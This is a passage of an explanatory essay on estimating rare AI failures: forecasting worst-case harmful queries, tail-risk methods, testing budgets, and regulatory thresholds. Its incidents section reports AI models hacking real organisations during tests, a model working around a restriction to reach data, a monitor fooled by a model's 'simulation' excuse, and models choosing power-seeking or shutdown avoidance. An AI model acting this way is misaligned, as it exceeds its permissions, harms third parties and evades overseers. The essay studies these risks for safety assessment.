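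Small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was just under 1 in a million, but for the riskiest paraphrase it was 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest paraphrases produced harmful answers sooner. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore vary the wording of requests as well as repeat them.

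### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

If queries differ this much, the few riskiest ones may cause most of the failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. For each test query, they measured the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then fitted a line to the ten highest values, after transforming them so that extreme value theory predicts a roughly straight line. If Q(n) is the probability that only 1 query in n exceeds, the line corresponds to

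−log Q(n) = K × n^(−c)

where K and c are constants that the fit determines.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% each have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when the queries become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the forecast is about 1 in 460 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. The testers can therefore forecast that some users will get a harmful answer fairly easily, even if they never saw one in testing.

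Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both before and after safety training. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

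The choice of curve affected how often the estimates were too low. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time. A simpler method underestimated it 72% of the time because it fitted a lognormal curve to all the test queries, and so inferred the tail from typical ones.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. The forecasts in that experiment were right 75% of the time about whether any query would produce harmful content in more than half its answers.

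They also forecast how often different instructions from a developer would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small test had made the bad option the more likely choice. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a system may act differently when it carries out a task.

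Jones and colleagues made no forecast for a set of queries more than 1,000 times larger than the test, and going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries is a millionfold increase. In one application, their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, increasingly so for longer extrapolations. They also assumed that the test and the larger set contain the same mix of queries. If users learn which queries cause failures and share them, the forecast will be too low.

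### Estimating failures that nobody has found

Both methods need a harmful answer, or at least a query with a measurable chance of producing one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the risk without finding any bad input. The concern is that an AI system might aim to cause harm but hide this during training. Such a system might reveal its aim so rarely that testers never find an input that makes it do so, though its chance of doing so would still be higher than an honest system's.

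The proposed method describes the activations in each layer of the network with a probability distribution, starting from the distribution of inputs, and calculates how each layer changes it. The result is a probability of catastrophic output. In one illustration, an action is catastrophic if it scores too high on 20 measures at once, and each score has a 1 in 100 chance of being too high. Assuming independence, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰. As with the steps of an attack, a common cause could raise that figure, here to as much as 1 in 100. The method also needs a program that recognises catastrophic actions, and nobody knows how to build a reliable one.

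In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested a related idea on tiny models with one, two or four layers. The model choosing one particular word or word fragment stood in for a catastrophe. To find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of input. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so simply counting how often the model chose the word would almost always have given zero.

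One method split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 recorded cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method did better than simple counting but worse than importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the target word. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its approach had not beaten importance sampling.

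Later experiments on the same task are more favourable to working with activations. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns zero. Recombining activations avoids this but tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent. Their own method moves towards the rare output in stages and multiplies the conditional probabilities. It was often more accurate when the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, but recombining activations could score better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily.

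Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors assessing catastrophic risk may prefer the higher estimates. That makes sense when they only need to decide whether a system passes. But an analyst calculating an expected loss needs the less biased estimate, because exaggerating one risk can divert money from a larger one.

Testers who can't see inside a model can also work in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep the ones that produce the worst behaviour, generate variations on them and repeat. If testers keep the worst tenth twice and 20% of the final group cause dangerous behaviour, the estimated chance that a random prompt does so is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500. The method needed as few as 200 queries and worked on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten models with downloadable weights. In the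 two commercial models, however, it measured only excessively long answers. The prompts were also artificial strings drawn from another model's vocabulary, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

### Underestimating what a system can do

Testers also measure capabilities, and insufficient effort biases those results more consistently. Completing a task shows that a system can do it, but a system may fail because testers wrote a poor prompt, allowed too few attempts or left out tools that an attacker would give it.

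Suppose a system succeeds at a hacking task on 2% of attempts. Testers who try ten times have an 82% chance of seeing no successes and recording that the system can't do the task. An attacker who can try 200 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

In the method of Murray and colleagues, this error affects every uplift estimate, because the experts base them all on the same benchmark scores. Consulting more experts therefore won't correct it. If weak testing leads them to put the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success rate and the damage each 30% too low, the expected loss, which is their product, is 76% too low.

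Capability tests can also exaggerate the danger. A system's training data may have included similar questions, and a self-contained puzzle is easier than an attack on a defended network. Both are reasons for caution in inferring real-world harm from a high score, but they don't make a low score from a rushed test more reliable.

One inexpensive check is to give the system more attempts, better tools or a better prompt on a few important tasks. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the testers haven't found the limit of what the system can do, and the experts should know this before they estimate the uplift.

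### How a small budget delays the warning

Difficult tasks are the most expensive to test, so evaluators with a tight budget can miss a dangerous capability just as it appears. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated this using data from the evaluation organisation METR, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. In that data, the length of task that AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months, and the cost of a test roughly doubled when the task was twice as long.

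In the simulation, testers evaluate the latest system every three months from 2025 to 2030 to detect when systems can first complete tasks that take about two weeks. The tasks in a full evaluation range from ones the system completes 90% of the time to ones it completes 10% of the time. Testers who can't afford to run all of them drop the longest first.

Under these assumptions, halving the budget roughly halves the length of the longest task that testers can afford, a difference of about seven months of progress. With a tenth of the budget, the difference is nearly two years. But the delay depends on how testers analyse the results.

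Bova compared two ways to decide when test results should raise an alarm. The first adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With much less than the full budget, this alarm came late and often did not come before 2030. Suppose there are four levels with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the threshold is 5. A system that completes every task in the first three levels scores 6. If testers can afford only the first two levels, no system can score more than 3, so the alarm cannot sound however capable the system is.

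The second way, which METR uses, is to fit a curve to how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, then read off the length at which the system would succeed half the time. This worked well even with large budget cuts, because testers can extend the curve beyond the tasks they ran.

The simulation probably makes the fitted curve look better than it would on real systems. Bova generated the simulated successes from the same type of curve that the method assumes, and gave every system the same slope, although the slopes in the real data varied a lot. A system that suddenly got better at long tasks would not follow a curve fitted to short ones. The simulation also leaves out the effort testers put into drawing out a system's abilities, which Bova lists as a future extension. Still, recording how hard each task is takes little effort and makes a small set of results much more informative.

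### Incidents during testing in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found unauthorised access in six, or about 1 in 23,500.

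At that rate, a review of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of finding nothing, and a review of 10,000 a 65% chance. The company would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even this estimate is optimistic, because four of the six runs used the same exercise and attacked the same organisation. Counting those four as one incident leaves three incidents and raises the number of runs needed to about 141,000, as many as the company reviewed.

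In September, Anthropic reported that its first review had also missed a fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious, so the total is seven runs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a far higher rate in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports 10 such runs out of 122 across all seven models tested.

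| Runs | Runs with an incident | Rate | Chance of seeing none in 10 runs | Chance of seeing none in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 | 10% | Almost zero |
| AISI, seven models | 10 of 122 | 1 in 12 | 43% | Almost zero |
| Anthropic, first review | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | 99.96% | 65% |
| Anthropic, wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million | Almost 100% | 99.99% |

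These rates measure slightly different things, since AISI counted a broader range of actions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute also deliberately gave the models open internet access and turned off some safety filters. In the runs that Anthropic reviewed, internet access was supposed to be off, and a model could attack a real target only where a mistake had left it on. Many transcripts in the wider search had nothing to do with cybersecurity. An analyst who needs the rate for hacking agents with internet access should start from the AISI figures, because using the 1 in 69 million would give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of millions.

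A single run can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. In July, Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that its newest model had stopped attacking once it realised the target was real. When researchers later restarted that model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

Automated monitors can also miss the failures that matter most. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this explanation. If a monitor used to count failures accepts a model's excuses for them, the count will be too low.

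Anthropic says it saw no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its tests before release. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. At a 30% rate, ten runs of the exercise have a 97% chance of showing the problem at least once. The earlier testing therefore seems to have missed the problem more because it didn't include this kind of situation than because it had too few runs.

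Building that exercise was much easier after the incidents had happened. The new models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would act harmfully against a real target.

Testers can use such an exercise to estimate a rare failure rate with few tests. They measure how often the system fails in the dangerous situation, then multiply by how often the situation arises in use. If a model fails 80% of the time in a situation that arises once in 20,000 runs, the overall failure rate is 1 in 25,000. Testers can measure the 80% with a few dozen runs and use existing records to estimate how often the situation arises. Measuring the overall rate directly would take tens of thousands of runs.

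This covers only one route to failure, so testers need to repeat it for others. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. These had minimal impact, but each could be the basis for a higher-stakes test of another route.

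## Allowing for the chance that the risk model is wrong

A risk model can contain an unnoticed mistake even if testers count failures correctly and experts judge every step well. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that for very unlikely catastrophes, the chance of such a mistake can matter far more than the probability the model produces.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

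Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, because no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, the report gives P(X given A), but its readers want P(X). The rules of probability connect the two:

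P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Arguments that look watertight sometimes have hidden flaws, so P(not A) is greater than zero. If the argument fails, the catastrophe may still be very unlikely, but nobody has shown that it is impossible, so P(X given not A) is also greater than zero. Ord and colleagues set both at 1 in 1,000 for illustration:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

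The result is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a more refined calculation that lowered the reported figure to 1 in a trillion would hardly change the result.

If the report had put the chance at 10%, the same two numbers would have changed it by only about 0.01 percentage points. But flaws should be more common in new fields. Suppose an AI risk model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and its users think there is a 20% chance that the model is seriously wrong and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The corrected figure is about 0.21%, or 21 times the model's. A model with a leak term still needs this correction, because the leak term covers only the routes missing from one scenario, while the flaw could be anywhere in the analysis.

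### Errors of theory, model and calculation

To estimate how likely an argument is to be sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. The theory is the general background knowledge, the model applies it to the problem, and the calculation works out the numbers. For an asteroid, the theory is a law of gravity, and the model includes the asteroid's position and speed and a decision about which other planets to ignore. The probability that the argument is sound is then

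P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

where T and M mean that the theory and the model are accurate enough for the purpose, and C means that the calculation is correct. If these probabilities are 99%, 90% and 98%, the argument has an 87% chance of being sound.

The physicist Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model wrongly left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

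Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so they looked at other fields. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers, but one statistical analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involved a dose error. From this, they guess that risk analysts make a mistake in roughly 1 in 1,000 simple calculations. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

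Most of those 11% were slips in rounding or copying, which seldom overturn a conclusion. An analyst who counts every slip as a flaw should therefore use a high P(not A) but a P(X given not A) close to the reported probability. Multiplying the frequency of small slips by the chance of catastrophe after a fundamental mistake would exaggerate the risk. Given this evidence, 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable illustrative figure for the probability of a serious flaw, but it is not a measured rate.

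*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, a 2026 paper, gives a recent AI example of a questionable risk model. Six reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument assumes that causing such harm would require the stealth of the most skilled humans. The reviewers found that DeepMind had not established this premise. They pointed to two software failures that caused large losses without any stealth. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost at least $2 billion in the UK alone, and in 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes.

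Neither accident involved anyone evading oversight, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage. If severe harm does not require exceptional stealth, better tests of stealth would not make the argument sound.

### The particle accelerators

Ord and colleagues applied their method to two particle accelerators, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Some people feared that RHIC might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars we can see. From this they calculated that the risk was below 1 in 500 million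 per year of operation.

The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the reported risk.

Critics did find errors. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, a 2016 paper, recounts that a second group of physicists had described the bound as 100 million times lower than safety required. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that by this standard, a 1 in 5 chance of destroying the Earth each year would be acceptable. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the group then changed its own most cautious bound by a factor of ten, to 1 in 50,000. When RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and put the risk below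 1 in a trillion per year.

For the LHC, the main worry was that it might create black holes. Its safety analysis used three arguments, each of which would still offer protection if the previous ones failed:

1. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have produced charged black holes that the Earth would have stopped, and the Earth has survived.
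3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it was enough. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a probability of only about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15% to stay within the limit. They saw no basis for such confidence without further argument. The LHC has since run without disaster, but this is little evidence of whether their caution was justified, because a risk many times above the limit would almost certainly have caused no disaster either.

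### Whether a flaw could mean less risk

One objection is that a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues answer that when the reported probability is tiny, practically any other estimate is higher. They accept that the correction lowers the estimate when a report calls a catastrophe almost certain.

RHIC is an awkward case for this reply because Tegmark and Bostrom calculated a bound 2,000 times lower than the original. A safety argument can be flawed even when there is no hidden danger, especially if the analysts used cautious assumptions throughout.

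But the reply holds even if some of the alternatives are lower. Suppose correcting a flaw is equally likely to multiply an estimate of 1 in a billion by 1,000 or divide it by 1,000. The average of the two results is about 1 in 2 million, 500 times the original estimate.

For less extreme estimates, the correction can easily lower the estimated risk. If a model gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, and its users think there is a 30% chance that the model is flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the corrected figure is 3.8%. Modellers who apply the formula only to reassuring results will therefore bias their estimates upward.

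### The number with no obvious source

Ord and colleagues call P(X given not A) the most difficult part of the formula and concede that we have very little idea what value to give it. The table uses their reported risk of 1 in a billion and their 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and varies only P(X given not A).

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
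| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

An analyst can therefore get almost any answer between the reported figure and 1 in 1,000. Assuming complete ignorance does not settle the answer, because the result then depends mainly on the highest probability the analyst is willing to consider. An analyst who gives equal weight to every power of ten from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 10²⁰ gets an average of 0.56%, but starting at 1 in 1,000 lowers the average to 0.006%.

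A better approach is to ask what one would have believed without the argument, since that is roughly what one should believe if the argument fails. Past attacks provide some guidance for AI-assisted cyberattacks, but there is much less evidence to draw on for strangelets or a loss of control over AI.

Past safety claims could also provide evidence. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) proposes that companies and regulators study how often such claims have been wrong, and how badly. In a workshop presentation, Strigini (2025) mentioned a forthcoming analysis of airworthiness directives, the orders that require airlines to correct unsafe conditions in certified aircraft. AI developers could start a similar record by checking their old safety arguments against later incidents.

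### Thorstad's case that the risks are exaggerated

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that people forget how small probabilities can be. The chance that an event causes an existential catastrophe could be 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻²⁰ or even 10⁻⁵⁰, and Thorstad thinks most events carry a risk that small or smaller. On this view, someone who writes 1 in 10,000 to mean "very unlikely" may be exaggerating the risk enormously.

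Thorstad criticises Toby Ord, among others. Ord helped develop the soundness formula and later estimated the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. He argued from the fossil record that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below 0.1% per century. Thorstad replies that this sets an upper limit but does not support any particular figure beneath it. For engineered pandemics, Ord cites laboratory escapes, the Soviet weapons programme and a Japanese cult that tried to make anthrax weapons. Thorstad objects that none of these shows that anyone could make a pathogen capable of ending civilisation.

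Thorstad adds that nobody would expect 10,000 repetitions of the COVID-19 pandemic to include an existential catastrophe. A commenter answered that the right comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far deadlier than COVID-19. They also noted that an estimate for the period to 2100 has to allow for advances in biotechnology.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad criticises people who respond to weak evidence for a dramatic claim by saying that even a 1% chance would matter. Anyone can invent dramatic claims, such as that everyone will one day be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. Claims that exclude one another cannot all have a 1% chance, so each needs evidence before we give it that probability. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, replied that he used the 1% only to illustrate how expected value works.

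Thorstad's criticism also applies to the soundness formula, though he is not discussing it there. In Ord and colleagues' example, no evidence supports the modest-sounding 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe given a flaw.

The point about competing claims is strongest for very specific scenarios. A risk model estimates the total probability of a whole class of scenarios, and a thousand mutually exclusive scenarios with a 1 in 100,000 chance each add up to 1%. Tiny probabilities also need to be justified. Ord and colleagues accept that people can know probabilities below 1 in a million, as they do for lotteries, but a lottery's organisers know exactly how it works. Nobody understands advanced AI well enough to justify a probability of 10⁻²⁰ for all routes to catastrophe combined. Thorstad's smallest figures also concern existential catastrophes, so they are little help in estimating the chance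 of a cyberattack that costs billions of dollars, since a faulty software update has already done that much damage by accident.

Thorstad's criticism is a good reason to demand evidence for P(X given not A), but it does not justify setting that probability to zero, because showing that a high estimate lacks support does not establish a low one.

### Independent arguments

Modellers can depend less on this number by making a flaw less likely to matter. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. However, the arguments have to fail for different reasons. If a fifth of the flaws affect both arguments, that chance rises to about 1 in 500.

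An AI developer might argue separately that a system lacks a dangerous ability, that monitoring would catch an attempt to use it, and that existing defences would limit the damage. If all three arguments rely on the same test of the system's abilities, a flaw in that test could undermine all of them.

Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and setting up one team to assess the risk and another to argue that the danger is real. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* is close to what the second team would write. The DeepMind review shows that outsiders can do this for AI at moderate cost, although the reviewers didn't have DeepMind's underlying hazard analyses and had limited contact with the company.

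### Several models with different structures

Better inputs will not reveal that a model's structure is wrong. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) comments on a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and an AI catastrophe. It argues that, for people with no reason to favour any outcome, the relations between the layers make catastrophe more likely than it first appears.

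A risk model's structure can change its estimate a lot. Suppose an analyst who claims to know nothing about four layers gives each a 50% chance of failing and assumes they fail independently. The chance that all four fail is then about 6%. Another analyst who claims to know just as little might instead list five outcomes, in which the first, second, third or fourth layer stops the danger or none does, and treat them as equally likely. The chance of catastrophe is then 20%, about three times as high.

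Running two or more models exposes such differences. Jackson and colleagues compare two designs for AI risk models, one based on separate scenarios and one on a Bayesian network. They list using multiple models as one of the field's open questions.

A team can use the size of the disagreement between models to decide what to work on next. In the earlier five-step attack, the model with independent steps gave a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the model with a common cause gave 5.9%. Even with 90% of the weight on the independent model, the average is 0.59%, nearly all of it from the common-cause model. The team should therefore spend its remaining time checking whether the common cause is real. If the two models had agreed to within a factor of two, the team would do better to look for mistakes they share, such as a wrong benchmark score used in both.

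As Thorstad's criticism shows, anyone can raise the average by adding an alarming model. The team should therefore justify the weight it gives each model. One test, which Ord and colleagues suggest for risk estimates in general, is whether the model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. A model that predicts ten times as many ordinary cyberattacks as occur should get less weight, though a model that passes the test may still be wrong about rare catastrophes. The team should also publish each model's result and weight, so that readers can substitute their own.

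### A floor for what the analysis can support

Safety engineers have worked out how doubt about an argument limits what it can prove. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who believes with confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failing when needed is below y. In the worst case, the system is certain to fail if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure is then at most

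x + y − xy

If an expert is 99% confident in a claim of 1 in 100,000, this comes to about 1%, nearly all of it from the expert's doubt. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000 this way, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe an expert who claimed that much.

Assuming certain failure is usually too pessimistic. Bishop and colleagues replace it with the worst probability that the assessor considers credible. If engineers are 99% confident in a claim of 1 in a billion and sure that the true probability is no worse than 1 in 1,000, the probability of failure is at most about 1 in 100,000. A modeller can calculate a floor in the same way, by multiplying the chance that the model is wrong by the worst credible probability of catastrophe if it is.

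| Chance that the model is wrong | Worst credible probability if it is | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |

The floor is the lowest probability the analysis can support, so a modeller can set it at 1 in 1,000 and still agree with Thorstad that the true probability may be far lower. Because the floor is based on a cautious worst case, modellers should not use it in place of their best estimate when they calculate expected loss.

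Choosing values for the first column is also difficult. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that confidence is hard to quantify, although trying to do so can improve the argument, and warns that a stronger safety claim may deserve less confidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a systematic way to calculate confidence from the parts of an argument, but someone still has to judge those parts. For a first AI risk model with no record of successful predictions, a 1 in 10 chance of a serious flaw seems more defensible than 1 in 1,000.

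Engineers have long made rougher allowances of this kind. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how doubts about how the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant was developed led to a tenfold reduction in its claimed reliability.

Safe operation can lower the minimum risk that engineers must assume because their model may be wrong. Suppose they are 80% confident that a system's chance of a catastrophic failure is at most 1 in 100,000 per use. Bishop and colleagues calculate that it takes about 1,000 uses without an accident to bring the worst-case estimate for the next use down to 1 in 10,000. Claiming an even lower chance of failure with the same 80% confidence would not help during this early period.

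A popular AI system is used more than 1,000 times a second, but, as with safety tests, only uses that resemble the dangerous situations provide much evidence that it is safe. Much of that evidence also stops applying when the developer releases a substantially more capable version.

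## Reporting the result and comparing it with a safety threshold

An estimate that is too low does more harm in some uses than in others. Suppose a risk model of AI-assisted cyberattacks leaves out attacks on the power grid. A bank can still use the model to find which step of a phishing attack is easiest to disrupt, but a regulator who relies on it to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release could make a disastrous mistake.

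### Uses of a lower-bound estimate

Jackson and colleagues warned that many current AI risk models may give only lower-bound estimates. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year and the listed scenarios add up to 1 in 500, the system fails however many scenarios are missing, provided the estimates for the listed ones are not too high.

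Analysts can also use a lower bound to rank safety measures if the measures affect the missing scenarios about equally, but often they don't. A phishing filter does nothing about attacks missing from the risk model, while restricting access to the AI system might hinder many of them. Incomplete models therefore tend to undervalue general measures.

### How much of the risk a model has to cover

If c is the share of the total risk that a model covers, and the probabilities are small enough to add up, then

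total probability = modelled probability / c

The total risk is therefore below a limit only if the model covers a share of it greater than the modelled probability divided by the limit. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year and the modelled probability is 1 in 10,000, the model must cover more than a tenth of the risk. If the modelled probability is 1 in 2,000, the model must cover more than half.

Covering even a tenth of the total risk may be difficult, since the launch-vehicle comparison suggested that the missed risk in an extremely rushed project can be nine times the known risk. A model that did equally badly would cover exactly a tenth, so a result of 1 in 10,000 would imply a total risk of 1 in 1,000, which is right at the limit.

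A lower result does not necessarily leave more room for error. If a team deletes scenarios that make up half of the modelled risk, the model seems to need only half as much coverage to pass, but its actual coverage has also halved.

Uncertainty about coverage raises the expected total risk. Suppose the model estimates a risk of 1 in 10,000, and a reviewer thinks it is equally likely to cover 50% or 5% of the total. The total is then either 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 500, and the average of the two, about 1 in 900, fails the safety threshold. Dividing 1 in 10,000 by the average coverage, 27.5%, would understate the risk at about 1 in 2,750, which passes.

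Coverage also depends on what the limit applies to. The table returns to the four-class example and leaves out the rarest class of event.

| What the limit applies to | True figure | Figure without the rarest class | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss in a year | 11.11% | 11.10% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a loss above 500 | 0.11% | 0.10% | 91% |
| Expected loss | 11.3 | 1.3 | 12% |
| Chance of a loss above 50,000 | 0.01% | 0 | 0% |

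A team could truthfully say that its model accounts for 99.9% of incidents, even if the model contains no information about the ones the safety threshold is meant to prevent.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules for advanced AI sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The European Union's code of practice requires developers who sign it to model each major risk, estimate its likelihood and severity, and compare the result with acceptance criteria they define themselves. They must also include a safety margin for weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that failed to draw out a system's full abilities. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties behind the code have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026.

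California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks, but the law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. A risk model written with this law in mind should at least report the probabilities of exceeding 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. SaferAI's cyber models estimate harm only in dollars, so they could supply only the second probability.

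New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million. The developers' existing frameworks do not fill the gap left by the laws. Jackson and colleagues note that most thresholds in these frameworks are qualitative, and that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently.

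American and European aviation regulators want each potentially catastrophic failure condition on a large passenger aircraft to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, explains the reasoning in its guidance. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

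The famous figure therefore applies to a single entry on a list, not to the whole aircraft. AI regulators would have to divide a limit in a similar way. If society tolerated a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year from all advanced AI, and there were 20 such systems of equal risk, each could have at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing one in a year. A system with a modelled probability of 1 in 10,000 would exceed that limit even if its risk model were complete.

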